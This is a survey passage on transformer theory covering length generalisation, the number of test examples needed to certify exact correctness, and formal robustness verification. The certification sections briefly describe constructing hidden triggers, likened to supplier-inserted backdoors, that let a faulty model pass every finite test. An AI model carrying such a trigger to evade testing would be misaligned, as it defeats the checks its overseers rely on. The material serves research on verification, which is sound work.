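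*Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) proves that no algorithm can decide whether two C-RASP programs are equivalent, even if they have only two layers. The proof starts from the fact that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in whole numbers, which is the negative answer to Hilbert's tenth problem. Any such equation can be broken down into steps of the form *x* = *c*, *x* + *y* = *z* and *x* × *y* = *z*. A string can then represent a proposed solution if the number of x's in it stands for the value of *x*, and likewise for the other variables.

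Checking an addition only requires comparing counts. For multiplication, the string has to be laid out in blocks. The string for 2 × 3 = 6 is

xx zzyZZY zzyZZY zzyZZY

without the spaces. It has two x's, three y's and six z's, and the capitals are there to help with checking. A counting program can verify that y and Y alternate, that at every y the z's outnumber the Z's by exactly the number of x's, and that at every Y the two are level. This forces every block to contain as many z's as there are x's, so the total number of z's is the product.

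Combining such checks gives a program that accepts at least one string exactly when the original equation has a solution. An algorithm that could decide whether any such program is equivalent to one that rejects everything could also decide whether any such equation has a solution, and no algorithm can do that. By the result of Chen and colleagues, there is therefore no computable bound on the training length.

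The earlier bounds still hold because they apply to narrower classes of programs or transformers. The two-layer programs of Chen and colleagues can't include constant offsets, as in "at most four more a's than b's". According to Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers* (2025) obtains exponential bounds for some two-layer transformers by requiring feedforward functions without sudden jumps. Every known way of turning C-RASP programs into transformers needs such a jump.

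The result changes if attention weights are rounded to a fixed number of bits. Spreading attention over enough tokens then rounds every weight to zero, so a head can count only up to some threshold. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues prove that these transformers correspond to the fragment of C-RASP without subtraction, and that a training length exponential in the size of the model is always enough and sometimes necessary. With *p* bits, a one-layer transformer can accept exactly the strings with at least $2^p$ a's. For *p* = 16, it rejects every string shorter than 65,536 letters, so on shorter training data it behaves exactly like a model that always answers "no". The fragment is also too weak to express "more a's than b's" for strings of every length.

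### What uncomputability means for one model

For any task that a program can solve, some finite training length is still enough for the idealised learner. A single length even works for all programs up to a given size, because there are only finitely many. But the theorem shows that no algorithm can compute such a length from the size.

It doesn't imply that any particular model fails on long inputs, or that nobody could prove a particular model correct. The program for "more a's than b's" is plainly correct at every length. If a model is wrong on some input, testing it on longer and longer inputs will eventually expose the error, but no general rule can determine when to stop testing. A model with a fixed context window has only finitely many possible inputs, so the obstacle there is the amount of computation needed to check them all.

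Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues suggest that length generalisation may break down in practice partly because it needs extremely long training strings. This is possible, but the programs in their proof are built to encode equations, and ordinary tasks may need only short strings. Parity, for example, fails for a different reason, which is that it has no C-RASP program.

### Deciding the question for regular languages

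Until recently, showing that a task has no program required a separate proof for each task. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (Yang, Veseli and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm that decides whether any given regular language has a program. A regular language is a set of strings that a machine with finitely many states can recognise.

Two very similar languages show what the algorithm has to detect. One consists of strings built from the blocks ab and bbaa, the other of strings built from ab and aabb. In the first language, the number of a's minus the number of b's is −1 both after the first b of a bbaa block and after its first three letters, bba, but the next letter must be b in the first case and a in the second. The two cases differ in a second count, the number of times the difference has reached −2 minus the number of a's that have brought it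 back to 0. This count is 0 after the first b and 1 after bba.

In the aabb language, the difference is 1 both after an opening a and after aab. But here a following b returns it to 0 in both kinds of block, so every completed ab block makes the second count wrong. No other count works, so the aabb language, unlike the bbaa language, has no program. When Yang, Veseli and colleagues trained transformers on strings of up to 50 letters from each language and tested them on strings of up to 150, the results differed sharply between the two languages.

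At each step, the algorithm searches for another such count that stays within fixed limits and separates situations that the earlier counts do not separate. There are only finitely many independent counts, so the search ends with either a program or a proof that no program exists. The running time is polynomial in the number of different effects that strings can have on the machine's state. That number can reach 10 billion for a machine with ten states.

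To test the predictions, Yang, Veseli and colleagues trained small GPT-2-style models without position encodings on 125 regular languages. The models had to track the machine's state on strings of up to 50 letters in training and up to 500 in testing. Accuracy stayed nearly perfect well beyond the training length on languages with a C-RASP program, but collapsed soon after that length on the others.

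The plotted results come from the best run for each language. The researchers chose each model's settings by its accuracy on the longest strings, then tried up to 1,000 random starting points to find five runs that were perfect at the training lengths. The failures are more convincing because even the best run failed. The successes show that training can find a solution that works on long strings, but not that it usually does.

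### Checking plans

In *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans*, Sarrof, Du and colleagues (2026) apply the same theory to a more practical task. The model reads a starting state, a list of actions and a goal, and decides whether the plan is valid. Longer plans may involve more objects, and so more distinct tokens, than any plan in training. Sarrof and colleagues therefore extend C-RASP to C\*-RASP, which can test whether two tokens refer to the same object without a separate rule for each object. They prove a theorem like that of Huang and colleagues for this language.

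Whether a program exists depends on how the actions work. Suppose a bag starts empty and there are two actions, adding a red ball and removing all red balls. If the rules allow adding only when the bag has no red ball, and removing only when it has one, then the bag contains a red ball exactly when additions outnumber removals. If the rules allow redundant actions, this test fails, because add, add, remove leaves the bag empty even though additions outnumber removals. The model then has to find the most recent action, which is the flip-flop task. Sarrof and colleagues prove that programs exist whenever every listed effect of an action changes something, and also whenever actions only make facts true.

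The researchers trained GPT-2-style models on plans of 11 to 100 actions and tested them on plans of 101 to 200. Accuracy stayed high in the domains with programs but fell with plan length in a bag domain that allowed redundant actions. In the puzzle Lights Out, where pressing a lamp toggles it and its neighbours, the models did no better than chance. They generalised perfectly once the researchers defined a separate action for each combination of states of the pressed lamp and its neighbours, which gives a corner lamp eight actions. Whoever writes the plan then does some of the work, because each action specifies the state of those lamps before the press.

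### Writing out the steps

A transformer that writes intermediate steps (a chain of thought) can in principle carry out any computation. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues, 2026) shows that, with a fixed vocabulary and standard position encodings, a transformer trained by the idealised learner mostly cannot learn to do this in a way that carries over to longer problems. If C-RASP can describe every step of the chain, the task as a whole belongs to TC⁰, the class of problems that threshold circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size can solve. Tracking five objects through a long series of rearrangements probably lies outside that class.

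The obstacles are again copying text with repeated symbols and finding the most recent value of something. Kraus and colleagues get round the copying problem by giving each position in the input or working memory its own label, called a signpost token. For the second problem, the model logs only changes of value, such as "0 to 1", and finds the current value by counting changes in each direction, as with the well-behaved bag. With both devices and an unlimited supply of signposts, they prove that the idealised learner can learn to simulate any computer program, with a chain whose length grows only in proportion to the program's running time. A real model's vocabulary is limited, but so is its context window, and signposts for half the positions in the window would be enough.

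The format matters even for parity. In the step-by-step method described earlier, the model looks up bit *t* of the input at step *t*, and the distance back to that bit grows without limit as inputs get longer. Kraus and colleagues instead have the model alternate between "even" and "odd", starting with "even", until it has written one more word than there are ones in the input. The last word is the answer, and the model only has to compare two counts.

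The researchers trained models with 25 million weights on problems of length up to 30. On parity, models using the new format generalised well to length 60, while those using a naive format failed. On rearrangements of five objects, signposts alone worked up to about 1.7 times the training length, and adding change logs improved the results further. These figures are for the three best seeds, chosen using data that included longer problems. In separate tests, prompts with number labels generally helped three existing models of 7 to 70 billion weights on problems of length 10 to 30. These tests don't measure length generalisation, because the models may have seen similar or longer problems in training.

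### Does C-RASP predict what larger models do?

C-RASP predicts very well when small models trained from scratch will succeed on longer inputs. Besides the 125 languages, Huang and colleagues tested 17 regular languages and 8 algorithmic tasks, training on lengths up to 50 and testing up to 150. C-RASP correctly separated successes from failures, much better than older measures of complexity did.

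The evidence on addition is less clear. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment in which models of 50 million to 3 billion weights, trained on 15-digit sums, could not add 20-digit numbers. Training on 30 digits, however, gave some success at 60. Addition has no C-RASP program, but the theory doesn't rule out success at twice the training length. The format may also have helped, since Kraus and colleagues list the experiment among the early uses of labels like their signposts.

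The largest controlled test is by Veitsman, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Born a Transformer*. They fine-tuned a pretrained GPT-2 with 1.5 billion weights on copying and retrieval tasks with inputs of up to 100 tokens, then tested it on inputs of 101 to 200 tokens. Its accuracy stayed perfect on all six tasks that have a C-RASP program, such as finding the token after the first occurrence of a given symbol. Accuracy dropped on all four tasks that don't have one, such as finding the token after the last occurrence, so pretraining had not removed the limits.

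C-RASP's predictions held only partly when Veitsman and colleagues prompted Llama and Qwen models of 7 to 70 billion weights without fine-tuning them. The models copied strings with repeated symbols almost perfectly up to 50 tokens, although C-RASP can't do this for every length. They did poorly at retrieval from the first occurrence, which C-RASP can do. They were also consistently better at finding the token to the right of a symbol than the one to its left, though the two tasks are equally hard according to the theory. But inputs of 50 tokens are much shorter than the documents in pretraining, so these results don't contradict a theory about inputs longer than those in training.

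On longer inputs, the errors looked more like what the theory suggests. When the same models copied 500-token paragraphs (approximately) of scrambled placeholder Latin, almost all their mistakes began at tokens that were followed by different tokens elsewhere in the paragraph. At those points, finding an earlier occurrence of the current token isn't enough to determine the next one.

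## How many test examples would certify that a model is exactly right?

If the input length is fixed, a model has finitely many possible inputs, and running it on all of them would show whether it is always right. An addition checker with 32-bit operands has about 1.6 × 10²⁹ inputs, which is too many to run. A smaller set of examples could still be enough if every wrong function the model might be computing fails on at least one of them.

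### The case for exactness

György, Lattimore and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Statistical Learning* that systems meant to reason should be right on every well-formed input, a goal they call exact learning, using a term from Dana Angluin's work in the 1980s. The rules of arithmetic or of a tax code determine the correct answer, and the developer of a general-purpose system doesn't know which inputs its users will submit. Doing well under every distribution of inputs means being right on every input, because a distribution can put all its weight on one input. György and colleagues add that even unlikely mistakes become unacceptable once a system has enough agency for them to be catastrophic.

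Strong models still make rare mistakes. Mohsenvand (2026), in *Sketchpad*, gave ten language models 220 long sums and products. The best, GPT-6.1 Sol, got 217 right, and its three wrong answers had the same form as the correct ones.

György and colleagues show why random data may not be enough to learn a rule exactly. In their example, a learner sees pairs of *m*-bit numbers and must work out whether the rule is "the left number is at least as large" or "the left number is strictly larger". The rules differ only when the two numbers are equal, which happens with probability $2^{-m}$ for random pairs. With fewer than $2^{m-1}$ random examples, every learner has at least a one-in-four chance of failing on at least one of the two rules. For 32-bit numbers, that threshold is about 2.1 billion examples. A single example with equal numbers, such as (5, 5), would be enough to tell the rules apart.

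### Certifying sets

A certifying set for a function *f* in a hypothesis class is a set of inputs, labelled with *f*'s answers, that no other function in the class fits. If a model belongs to the class and answers all of these examples correctly, it computes *f*. The idea comes from research on teaching. In *On the Complexity of Teaching* (1991), Goldman and Kearns defined the teaching dimension of a class as the number of examples a helpful teacher must show to single out any function in it.

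The pair (5, 5) is a certifying set if the class contains only the two comparison rules. If the class contains every possible function, the only certifying set is the whole input space, because changing the answer to any untested input gives another function in the class. Test results therefore prove that a model is exactly right only together with a claim about which functions it could be computing.

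The size of a certifying set can also vary greatly within one class. *On teaching sets of k-threshold functions* (2015) uses a known result about a class with one function that always answers "no" and *N* functions that each answer "yes" on only one input, different for each function. One example certifies any of the *N* functions, but certifying the function that always answers "no" takes *N*.

Every finite class of functions contains at least one that can be certified with few test examples. We can find one by choosing an input on which the functions disagree, keeping only those that give the less common answer, and repeating until one function remains. Each step removes at least half of the functions, so a class of *M* functions needs at most about log₂ *M* steps, and the chosen inputs certify the remaining function. However, this may not be the function we want to certify.

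### One example removes at most one wrong function

*Certification from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under Minimal Overparametrization* (Back de Luca and Fountoulakis, 2026) proves that certifying sets can become very large when the class grows only slightly. Suppose the class contains the correct function *f* and *N* wrong functions, and no two of the wrong functions err on the same input. An example rules out a wrong function only if that function gets it wrong, so each example rules out at most one of the *N*. With fewer than *N* examples, at least one wrong function answers them all correctly, so every certifying set for *f* has at least *N* examples. Choosing each example based on earlier answers does not reduce this number, because each one still rules out at most one wrong function.

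To make *N* exponentially large, Back de Luca and Fountoulakis select *t* of the *n* input bits. These bits can form $2^t$ patterns, and every input contains exactly one of them. For each pattern, they construct a function that gives the same fixed answer on every input with that pattern and matches *f* on all other inputs. They choose the fixed answer to be wrong on at least half of the inputs with that pattern. No two of these $2^t$ functions are wrong on the same input, so certifying *f* within any class that contains them all requires at least $2^t$ examples.

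Very little extra capacity is needed to include these functions. A threshold gate adds up its inputs with whole-number weights and outputs 1 if the total reaches a set threshold, and 0 otherwise. A threshold circuit is a network of such gates without loops, and its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. One extra gate can detect a pattern. For the pattern 101, the gate tests whether

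$$x_1-x_2+x_3\ge 2$$

which only 101 satisfies. The gate's output then feeds into the final gate with a weight larger than all the other weights combined. When the pattern is present, this fixes the answer, and otherwise it adds zero and changes nothing.

The theorem applies to any function that a threshold circuit with at most *s* gates and depth at most *d* computes, for every input length *n*, every *s* and every *d* of at least 2. Among threshold circuits with up to *s* + 1 gates and the same maximum depth, every certifying set for that function must contain all $2^n$ possible inputs.

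In one of their examples, the function accepts a string of *n* bits if the string contains exactly one 1 or consists entirely of 1s. Two threshold gates can compute this function. Among threshold circuits with at most two gates and depth 2, its smallest certifying set has $n(n-1)/2+2n+2$ examples. For *n* = 20, that is 232 of the 1,048,576 possible strings. If the class also allows a third gate, the certifying set must contain all 1,048,576.

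### The same result for transformers

Threshold circuits are relevant to transformers because a transformer has a fixed number of layers, and each layer computes mostly in parallel. Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that threshold circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size can simulate log-precision transformers, in which the number of bits per value grows with the logarithm of the input length. Chiang (2024), in *Transformers in DLOGTIME-Uniform TC⁰*, extended the result to transformers in which the number of bits per value grows polynomially with the input length.

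Conversely, *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025) proves that transformers can compute everything in this class of threshold circuits if enough filler tokens follow the input. Without padding, a result about all threshold circuits does not necessarily apply to transformers, so Back de Luca and Fountoulakis prove their result for transformers separately.

The theorem covers transformers with averaging-hard attention, which divides attention equally among the tokens tied for the highest score. It holds for every input length *n*, every architecture of this kind and every numerical precision above a fixed minimum. If the architecture is enlarged by one attention head in the last layer and six coordinates in the residual stream, certifying any function that the original could compute takes many examples. For every *t* from 1 to *n*, a certifying set within the enlarged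 class has at least $2^t$ examples, which means every input when *t* = *n*.

The extra head detects whether the input contains a chosen pattern. Four of the new coordinates record whether each bit matches the pattern, contradicts it or lies outside it. The head gives a score of 2 to contradicting bits, 1 to matching bits and 0 to the rest. If any bit contradicts the pattern, the head attends only to contradicting bits and outputs 0. If none does, it attends to the matching bits and outputs 1. The other two coordinates carry copies of this output to the end of the network, where they override the original answer. Forcing a "reject" takes both copies, because a single copy could leave the final score at exactly zero, which counts as "accept".

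If the original class has polynomially many weights and log precision, the halving argument shows that some function in it has a certifying set of polynomial size. Adding the head and six coordinates makes even that function exponentially hard to certify. Developers rarely know the smallest architecture that can do a task, so most trained transformers probably have at least this much spare capacity.

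Averaging-hard attention is a simplification, though perhaps not an important one. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (Svete, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) proves that log-precision transformers with softmax attention can exactly reproduce those with averaging-hard attention, if the softmax's sharpness can depend on the input length. This doesn't show that one head and six coordinates would also be enough with softmax.

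### Why a fixed error rate is cheap

Certification needs far fewer examples if the tester accepts a fixed error rate ε, with all inputs equally likely. A random example then has a probability greater than ε of ruling out any given function whose error rate is above ε. Of *M* functions, the expected number that have too high an error rate but are not ruled out by *m* random examples is less than $M(1-\varepsilon)^m$. This falls below 1 once *m* reaches $(\ln M)/\varepsilon$, so some set of that size rules out every function with too high an error rate. Since ln *M* is at most proportional to the number of bits in the weights, the set need not grow exponentially with the input length. For one finished model, a held-out test with Hoeffding's bound needs even fewer examples, because the bound doesn't depend on *M*.

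But the number of mistakes that a fixed error rate allows grows exponentially with operand length. For the checker with 32-bit operands, a rate of 1% allows about 1.6 × 10²⁷ wrong answers.

If the tester limits the number of mistakes instead, certification again takes many examples. With 10-bit operands, the input has 31 bits (20 for the operands and 11 for the proposed sum), so there are 2.1 billion possible inputs. Suppose the tester tolerates up to 1,000 mistakes. Patterns of 20 bits give 1,048,576 wrong functions, each with at least 1,024 mistakes, so ruling them all out still takes more than a million examples.

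### Trained addition checkers

Back de Luca and Fountoulakis also tested trained models on a binary version of the addition checker's task. For each of three operand sizes, they trained 150 small transformers with about 205,000 weights each. During training, the models also received the correct sum bits and carries. For each pair of operands, the data contained the correct sum and every version of it with one bit flipped.

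The researchers accepted a model only when it made no errors on two fixed sets, one of training examples and one of validation examples. At 10 bits, each set had 240,000 examples. They then tested the accepted models on the quarter of operand pairs they had held out.

| Operand size | Held-out examples | Faulty models out of 150 | Median errors per faulty model | Fewest examples that expose all faulty models |
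|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 bits | 163,840 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 10 bits | 3,145,728 | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| 12 bits | 58,720,256 | 44 | 15.5 | 40 |

The faulty models mostly erred on different inputs. At 10 bits, no two of the ten faulty models shared an error on the held-out examples, so exposing all of them takes ten examples. At 12 bits, 40 of the 44 had entirely separate errors.

The ten examples are easy to choose only if you already know where the errors are. At 10 bits, random sampling needs 3,010,601 held-out examples, or 96% of the pool, for a 95% chance of finding an error in every one of the ten models. One model has only a single error, and a 95% chance of finding it requires sampling 95% of the pool.

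A more typical faulty model has five errors among the 3,145,728 examples. If the tester samples a fraction *q* of the pool, the chance of missing all five is about $(1-q)^5$. Reducing this chance to 5% requires *q* = 0.45, or about 1.4 million examples. If errors were equally common among the validation examples, a check of 240,000 would find 0.4 errors on average and none about two times in three, so it is unsurprising that such a model passed. Measured by average error, the model is nearly perfect, with one mistake in about 630,000 examples.

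Focusing tests on inputs where errors are likely helps only partly. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis tried a smaller pool of only the correct sums and flips of the three highest bits. At 10 bits, this pool was a third of the size and included 65 of the 72 inputs on which some model failed. But some models made only one error in the pool, so a 95% chance of catching such a model still required sampling 95% of the pool. At 12 bits, one faulty model made no errors in the smaller pool.

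The number of faulty models rose with operand size, partly because the larger test sets could reveal rarer errors. The median faulty model made about 12 errors per million examples at 8 bits and 0.3 per million at 12 bits. Models with no held-out errors may still make errors outside the test, since at 10 bits it covered 12 of the 2,048 possible answers to each held-out sum.

### Does training produce such models?

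The theorems count every function that some setting of the weights could compute, even if training would never find it. Each wrong function in the proof contains a deliberate trigger, and there is no evidence that ordinary training would produce $2^n$ of them. They resemble backdoors that someone who controls training might insert, so the theorem is most directly relevant when a tester has reason to distrust a model's supplier.

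If training could return only a few functions, a small certifying set might be enough. The experiment gives some evidence about this, since the errors of honestly trained models rarely overlapped. But it covers only small models and three operand sizes, and Back de Luca and Fountoulakis say it does not establish how certifying sets for trained models grow with input length.

György and colleagues give a reason to doubt that the preferences of training help much. Reversing all the labels and swapping the two numbers turns "at least as large" into "strictly larger". A learner that treats both labels and all input positions alike therefore favours neither rule and needs about as many random examples as before. This covers ordinary feedforward networks trained by gradient descent, and György and colleagues state that a similar result applies to transformers.

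Relying on training would require a proof about the model it produces. *Learning to Execute Graph Algorithms Exactly with Graph Neural Networks* (2026) derives guarantees of this kind, but for infinitely wide graph neural networks.

### Using more than final answers

The theorems also assume that the tester sees only inputs and final answers. In Angluin's theory of exact learning, a learner can make two kinds of query. With a membership query, it chooses an input and learns the correct answer, which gives it only another labelled example. With an equivalence query, it proposes a complete function and receives either confirmation or an input on which the function is wrong. One counterexample exposes a faulty model, however rare its errors. But whoever answers the query must be able to find the error, so the hard part becomes building a trusted verifier.

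Records of intermediate steps provide more information per example. In *Differentiable Exact Learning*, Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026) trained small recurrent controllers that read and write symbols on a grid. The training data showed each symbol read, each symbol written and each move, but not the internal state of the program being imitated. From 25 such records of binary additions with operands of at most three digits, a controller learned to add 5,000-digit numbers, the longest tested. Papazov and colleagues extracted a finite set of rules from the trained weights and proved that the rules carry out addition exactly. Proving the same for the neural controller itself requires additional assumptions, which they support with experiments.

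Another option is to restrict the model's input enough that every possible case can be tested. Mohsenvand's system, Sketchpad, does arithmetic on a grid with a fine-tuned Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small model that processes text and images. At each step the model receives only three cells and the name of the current operation, and ordinary software writes down its output and moves to the next cells. Only 2,446 different inputs can occur. Mohsenvand proves that if the model is right on all of them, its arithmetic is exact for numbers of any length. The model passed all 2,446 in a check that took 3.5 minutes on a laptop. The guarantee also depends on the surrounding software, which Mohsenvand has not formally verified.

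The guarantee does not hold without this restriction. Mohsenvand also proves that no finite set of tests is enough if each step can read the earlier steps, as in a chain of thought. For any such set, some model passes every test but fails on a longer calculation. In the construction, an attention head pushes towards the wrong answer, and its influence grows strong enough to change the output only when the text is longer than anything tested.

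Knowing a model's internal structure can also reduce the number of tests. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis's checkers compute the bits of the sum from the operands alone, then compare them with the proposed answer. At 10 bits, a tester who knows this could run the network once for each of the 1,048,576 operand pairs, then use simple arithmetic to work out its response to all 2.1 billion inputs.

With full access to the weights, the saving can be much larger. *Spec2Weights* takes a tenth of a second to certify that a network validates 16-digit card numbers correctly on all 10¹⁶ possible inputs. The network's hidden units can reach only 145 combinations of running totals, so it is enough to check those instead of every card number. The network has no attention layers and its weights follow a simple pattern, but trained transformers rarely have such a convenient structure.

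## What can be proved about a transformer for every input in a region?

The theorems about certifying sets assume a tester who sees only a model's inputs and answers. Someone who also has the weights can reason about infinitely many inputs at once, because every layer is a known formula. Researchers most often try to prove local robustness this way, which means proving that a classifier gives the same answer on every input within a given distance of a chosen input.

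Suppose a classifier assigns the input *x* to some class. For any other input *x′*, let the margin *m*(*x′*) be the score of that class minus the highest score of any other class. The classifier is robust at *x* with radius ε if

$$m(x')>0\quad\text{for every }x'\text{ with }\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon$$

The choice of norm determines what counts as close. Under the ℓ∞ norm, every entry of the input may change by up to ε. The ℓ₂ norm is ordinary straight-line distance, and the ℓ₁ norm adds up the sizes of all the changes, so under both, the more one entry changes, the less the others can.

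Robustness is a sensible requirement for images, where a slight change in brightness should not change the label. It makes no sense for the addition checker, because changing one digit of 555+446=1001 makes the sum wrong, so a correct checker has to change its answer. Text also has no continuous neighbourhoods until the model turns its tokens into vectors.

A sound verifier never declares a false property true. A complete verifier also settles every case, with either a proof or a counterexample. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) explains that exact answers can take time exponential in the size of the network, so most work on transformers uses faster methods that are sound but incomplete. When such a method fails to prove robustness, the model may not be robust, or the method's estimates may be too loose.

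### Following a region through the layers

Bound propagation starts with the range of every input entry and computes limits, layer by layer, on every value the network can produce. The simplest version keeps only a lowest and a highest value for each quantity, but quickly loses precision. For example, if *x* lies between 0 and 1, then *x*+1 lies in [1, 2] and *x*−1 lies in [−1, 0]. Subtracting the second range from the first gives [1, 3], although the difference is always 2.

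CROWN, a widely used method, avoids this by bounding each quantity above and below with linear functions of the input. The two occurrences of *x* then cancel. For a transformer, the calculation goes through these steps:

1. The queries, keys and values are linear functions of the token vectors, so linear bounds pass through without any approximation.
2. Each attention score is a sum of products, one entry of the query times one entry of the key. A product is not linear, so the verifier needs linear functions that lie above and below it.
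3. Softmax turns the scores into attention weights, which requires another approximation.
4. The head multiplies the weights by the values, so there are products to bound again.
5. The feedforward part applies its nonlinear function, often the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0. If its input *z* lies in [−1, 2], the output lies below the line 2(*z*+1)/3 and above any line α*z* with α between 0 and 1.

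After the last layer, the verifier has a lower bound on the margin. If that bound is positive, the classifier is robust throughout the region. Each approximation adds some slack, and later layers can magnify it, so a deep network may be robust even though its computed bound is far below zero.

### Two planes above a product

Take a query entry *q* in [−1, 2] and a key entry *k* in [1, 3]. Within these ranges (*q*+1)(3−*k*) is never negative, and neither is (2−*q*)(*k*−1). Multiplying out gives two upper bounds on the product:

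$$qk\le 3q-k+3\qquad\text{and}\qquad qk\le q+2k-2$$

Each is a plane above the curved surface *qk*, and neither is closer to it everywhere. At *q* = 0 and *k* = 2, where the true product is 0, the first plane gives 1 and the second gives 2. At *q* = 2 and *k* = 1, the first gives 8 and the second gives the exact value, 2. The same method gives two planes below the surface, with values −1 and −2 at *q* = 0 and *k* = 2.

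Earlier verifiers always used the same plane. Taking the lower of the two upper planes at each point would be tighter, but the result has a crease, and following both sides of every crease would double the number of cases at each product. Liu and colleagues write the lower of the planes *U*₁ and *U*₂ as

$$\min(U_1,U_2)=U_1-\mathrm{ReLU}(U_1-U_2)$$

and replace the ReLU with the line α(*U*₁−*U*₂) that lies below it. The result is (1−α)*U*₁ + α*U*₂, a single plane that mixes the two. It is a valid upper bound for every α from 0 to 1, so a verifier can choose α freely without risking a false proof.

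Liu and colleagues try two ways of choosing α. The first is a quick rule that picks 0 or 1 according to the range of *U*₁−*U*₂, which is −6 to 6 in the example. This range is always symmetric if the verifier uses only the separate ranges of *q* and *k*, so the rule can help only when the verifier also tracks how *q* and *k* vary together. The second adjusts every α by gradient steps, as in training, to raise the final bound on the margin, and stops as soon as that bound is positive.

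They tested both on ten models that classify film and business reviews as positive or negative. Eight were transformers with 1 to 6 layers, and two were versions of TinyBERT, a compact four-layer language model. In each of 140 tasks per model, they changed the vector of one word and looked for the largest ℓ₁ radius they could certify. The gains were small or absent for one-layer models. Adjusting α increased the certified radius by up to 3.6 times with six layers and by up to about 2.7 times for TinyBERT. The adjusted bounds did worse than the earlier method in only one task.

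The improvement takes a lot of computing. For the six-layer model trained on film reviews, the average time rose from 11 seconds to 16 minutes. The standard models also use a simplified normalisation that leaves out the variance.

A larger radius is also hard to interpret for text because, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge, the region around a word's vector may contain few vectors of actual words. If the region does contain a synonym's vector, the certificate guarantees that substituting that synonym will not change the model's prediction.

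### The worst case of a softmax

Softmax is harder to bound than a product because every weight depends on every score. Rezazadeh and Davoodi (2026), in *Vertex-Softmax*, solve one version of the problem exactly. Suppose a verifier knows that each score $s_j$ lies between $\ell_j$ and $u_j$. It also has a coefficient $c_j$ for each token, a lower bound on how much the margin gains per unit of attention to that token. The task is to find the smallest possible value of

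$$\frac{\sum_j c_j e^{s_j}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

This is a weighted average of the coefficients, and ρ is its smallest possible value. Giving a token more weight pulls the average towards its coefficient, so in the worst case every token with a coefficient below ρ has its highest score and every token with a coefficient above ρ has its lowest. Since ρ isn't known in advance, the algorithm sorts the tokens by coefficient in increasing order, gives the first *m* their highest scores and the rest their lowest, and computes the average for every *m* from 0 to the number of tokens. The smallest of these averages is exactly ρ.

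With coefficients −1, 0 and 2 and all scores between 0 and 1, there are four candidates:

| Tokens given their highest score | Weighted average |
|---|---|
| none | 0.333 |
| the first | −0.152 |
| the first two | −0.112 |
| all three | 0.333 |

The minimum is −0.152. A cruder method would find the range of each attention weight separately, then combine the highest possible weight on the first token, 0.576, with the lowest possible weight on the third, 0.155. That gives −0.265, which no set of scores can produce. For 49 tokens, the algorithm checks 50 candidates instead of all the roughly 560 trillion combinations of highest and lowest scores.

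Rezazadeh and Davoodi also prove that no sound method can do better using only the coefficients and the separate score ranges. A better method would need other information, such as how the scores move together. If the three scores in the example always rose and fell by the same amount, the attention weights would never change, and the average would stay at 0.333.

They tested the algorithm on small one-layer attention models that classify handwritten digits from the MNIST collection. The models split each image into patches and treat each patch as a token. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so a perturbation of 0.03 changes each pixel by up to about 8 of 255 grey levels. The table gives the share of correctly classified images that each method certified.

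| Digits | Tokens | Perturbation | CROWN | With Vertex-Softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 16 | 0.02 | 73.8% | 91.6% |
| 0 and 1 | 16 | 0.03 | 20.3% | 77.8% |
| 0 and 1 | 16 | 0.05 | 0.2% | 26.0% |
| 0 and 1 | 49 | 0.03 | 46.5% | 92.5% |
| all ten | 16 | 0.02 | 3.3% | 12.9% |
| all ten | 16 | 0.03 | 0.1% | 1.2% |

The models are the same in both columns, so the large differences come entirely from the looseness of the older bounds. The 1.2% for ten digits leaves open whether the other 98.8% of images are vulnerable, because even with an exact treatment of softmax, the bounds are too loose elsewhere.

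The gains are smaller when a feedforward part follows the attention. On images of clothing with a perturbation of 0.02, one model classified 70.8% of images correctly. CROWN certified 5.6% of images, and a combination of both methods certified 14.0%. On MNIST, the combination took about 1.1 seconds per image, roughly ten times as long as CROWN. Finding the coefficients and score ranges took nearly all of that time, while the softmax algorithm took about 0.0002 seconds.

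### What size of network can verifiers handle?

Branch and bound can make an incomplete method complete. If the bound for a region is inconclusive, the verifier splits the region, or splits the cases inside the network, and bounds each part separately. It keeps splitting until it has proved the property for every part or found a counterexample, but the number of parts can grow exponentially. Rezazadeh and Davoodi tested a leading branch-and-bound tool on 24 small attention problems with four tokens. With a limit of ten minutes per problem, the tool certified 7, while their own incomplete method certified 12 in a fraction of a second each.

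The annual verification competition, VNN-COMP, shows what network sizes the developers of these tools consider worth attempting. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report on seven tools and 25 sets of problems in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The best tools combined linear bound propagation on graphics processors with branch and bound.

The transformer problems used two image classifiers with two or three layers and 68,000 to 76,000 weights. Their designers replaced layer normalisation with a simpler kind, and the classifiers labelled only about 60% of ordinary images correctly. The task was to prove that a classifier's answer stays the same when each colour value changes by at most 1 on a scale of 0 to 255. A language model with 7 billion weights is about 90,000 times as large as the larger classifier.

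Some other networks in the competition were much larger. One image classifier, which is not a transformer, had 138 million weights, but some of its problems varied only a single pixel. An image generator with up to 68 million weights, available in a version with transformer layers, had only five varying inputs. The number of weights is therefore a poor measure of difficulty unless you also know how many inputs may vary and by how much.

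The competition's main text problems don't require a proof about the transformer itself. A transformer language model first turns each sentence and its reworded versions into vectors, and the designers draw a box around them. The verifier then has to prove that a separate classifier with about 4,000 weights gives the same answer everywhere in the box. A box built from rewordings is more meaningful than a ball around one word, but the guarantee covers only vectors inside the box, and another rewording could fall outside it.

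A program can also be unsound even when the algorithm it implements is sound. Under the strict rules for the main set of problems, Kaulen and colleagues counted 62 answers that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample, 55 of them from a tool whose developer describes its positive answers as unsound. Some disputes arose because rounding differs between machines, so a counterexample found on one computer could fail on another.

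### Certificates from a limit on slope

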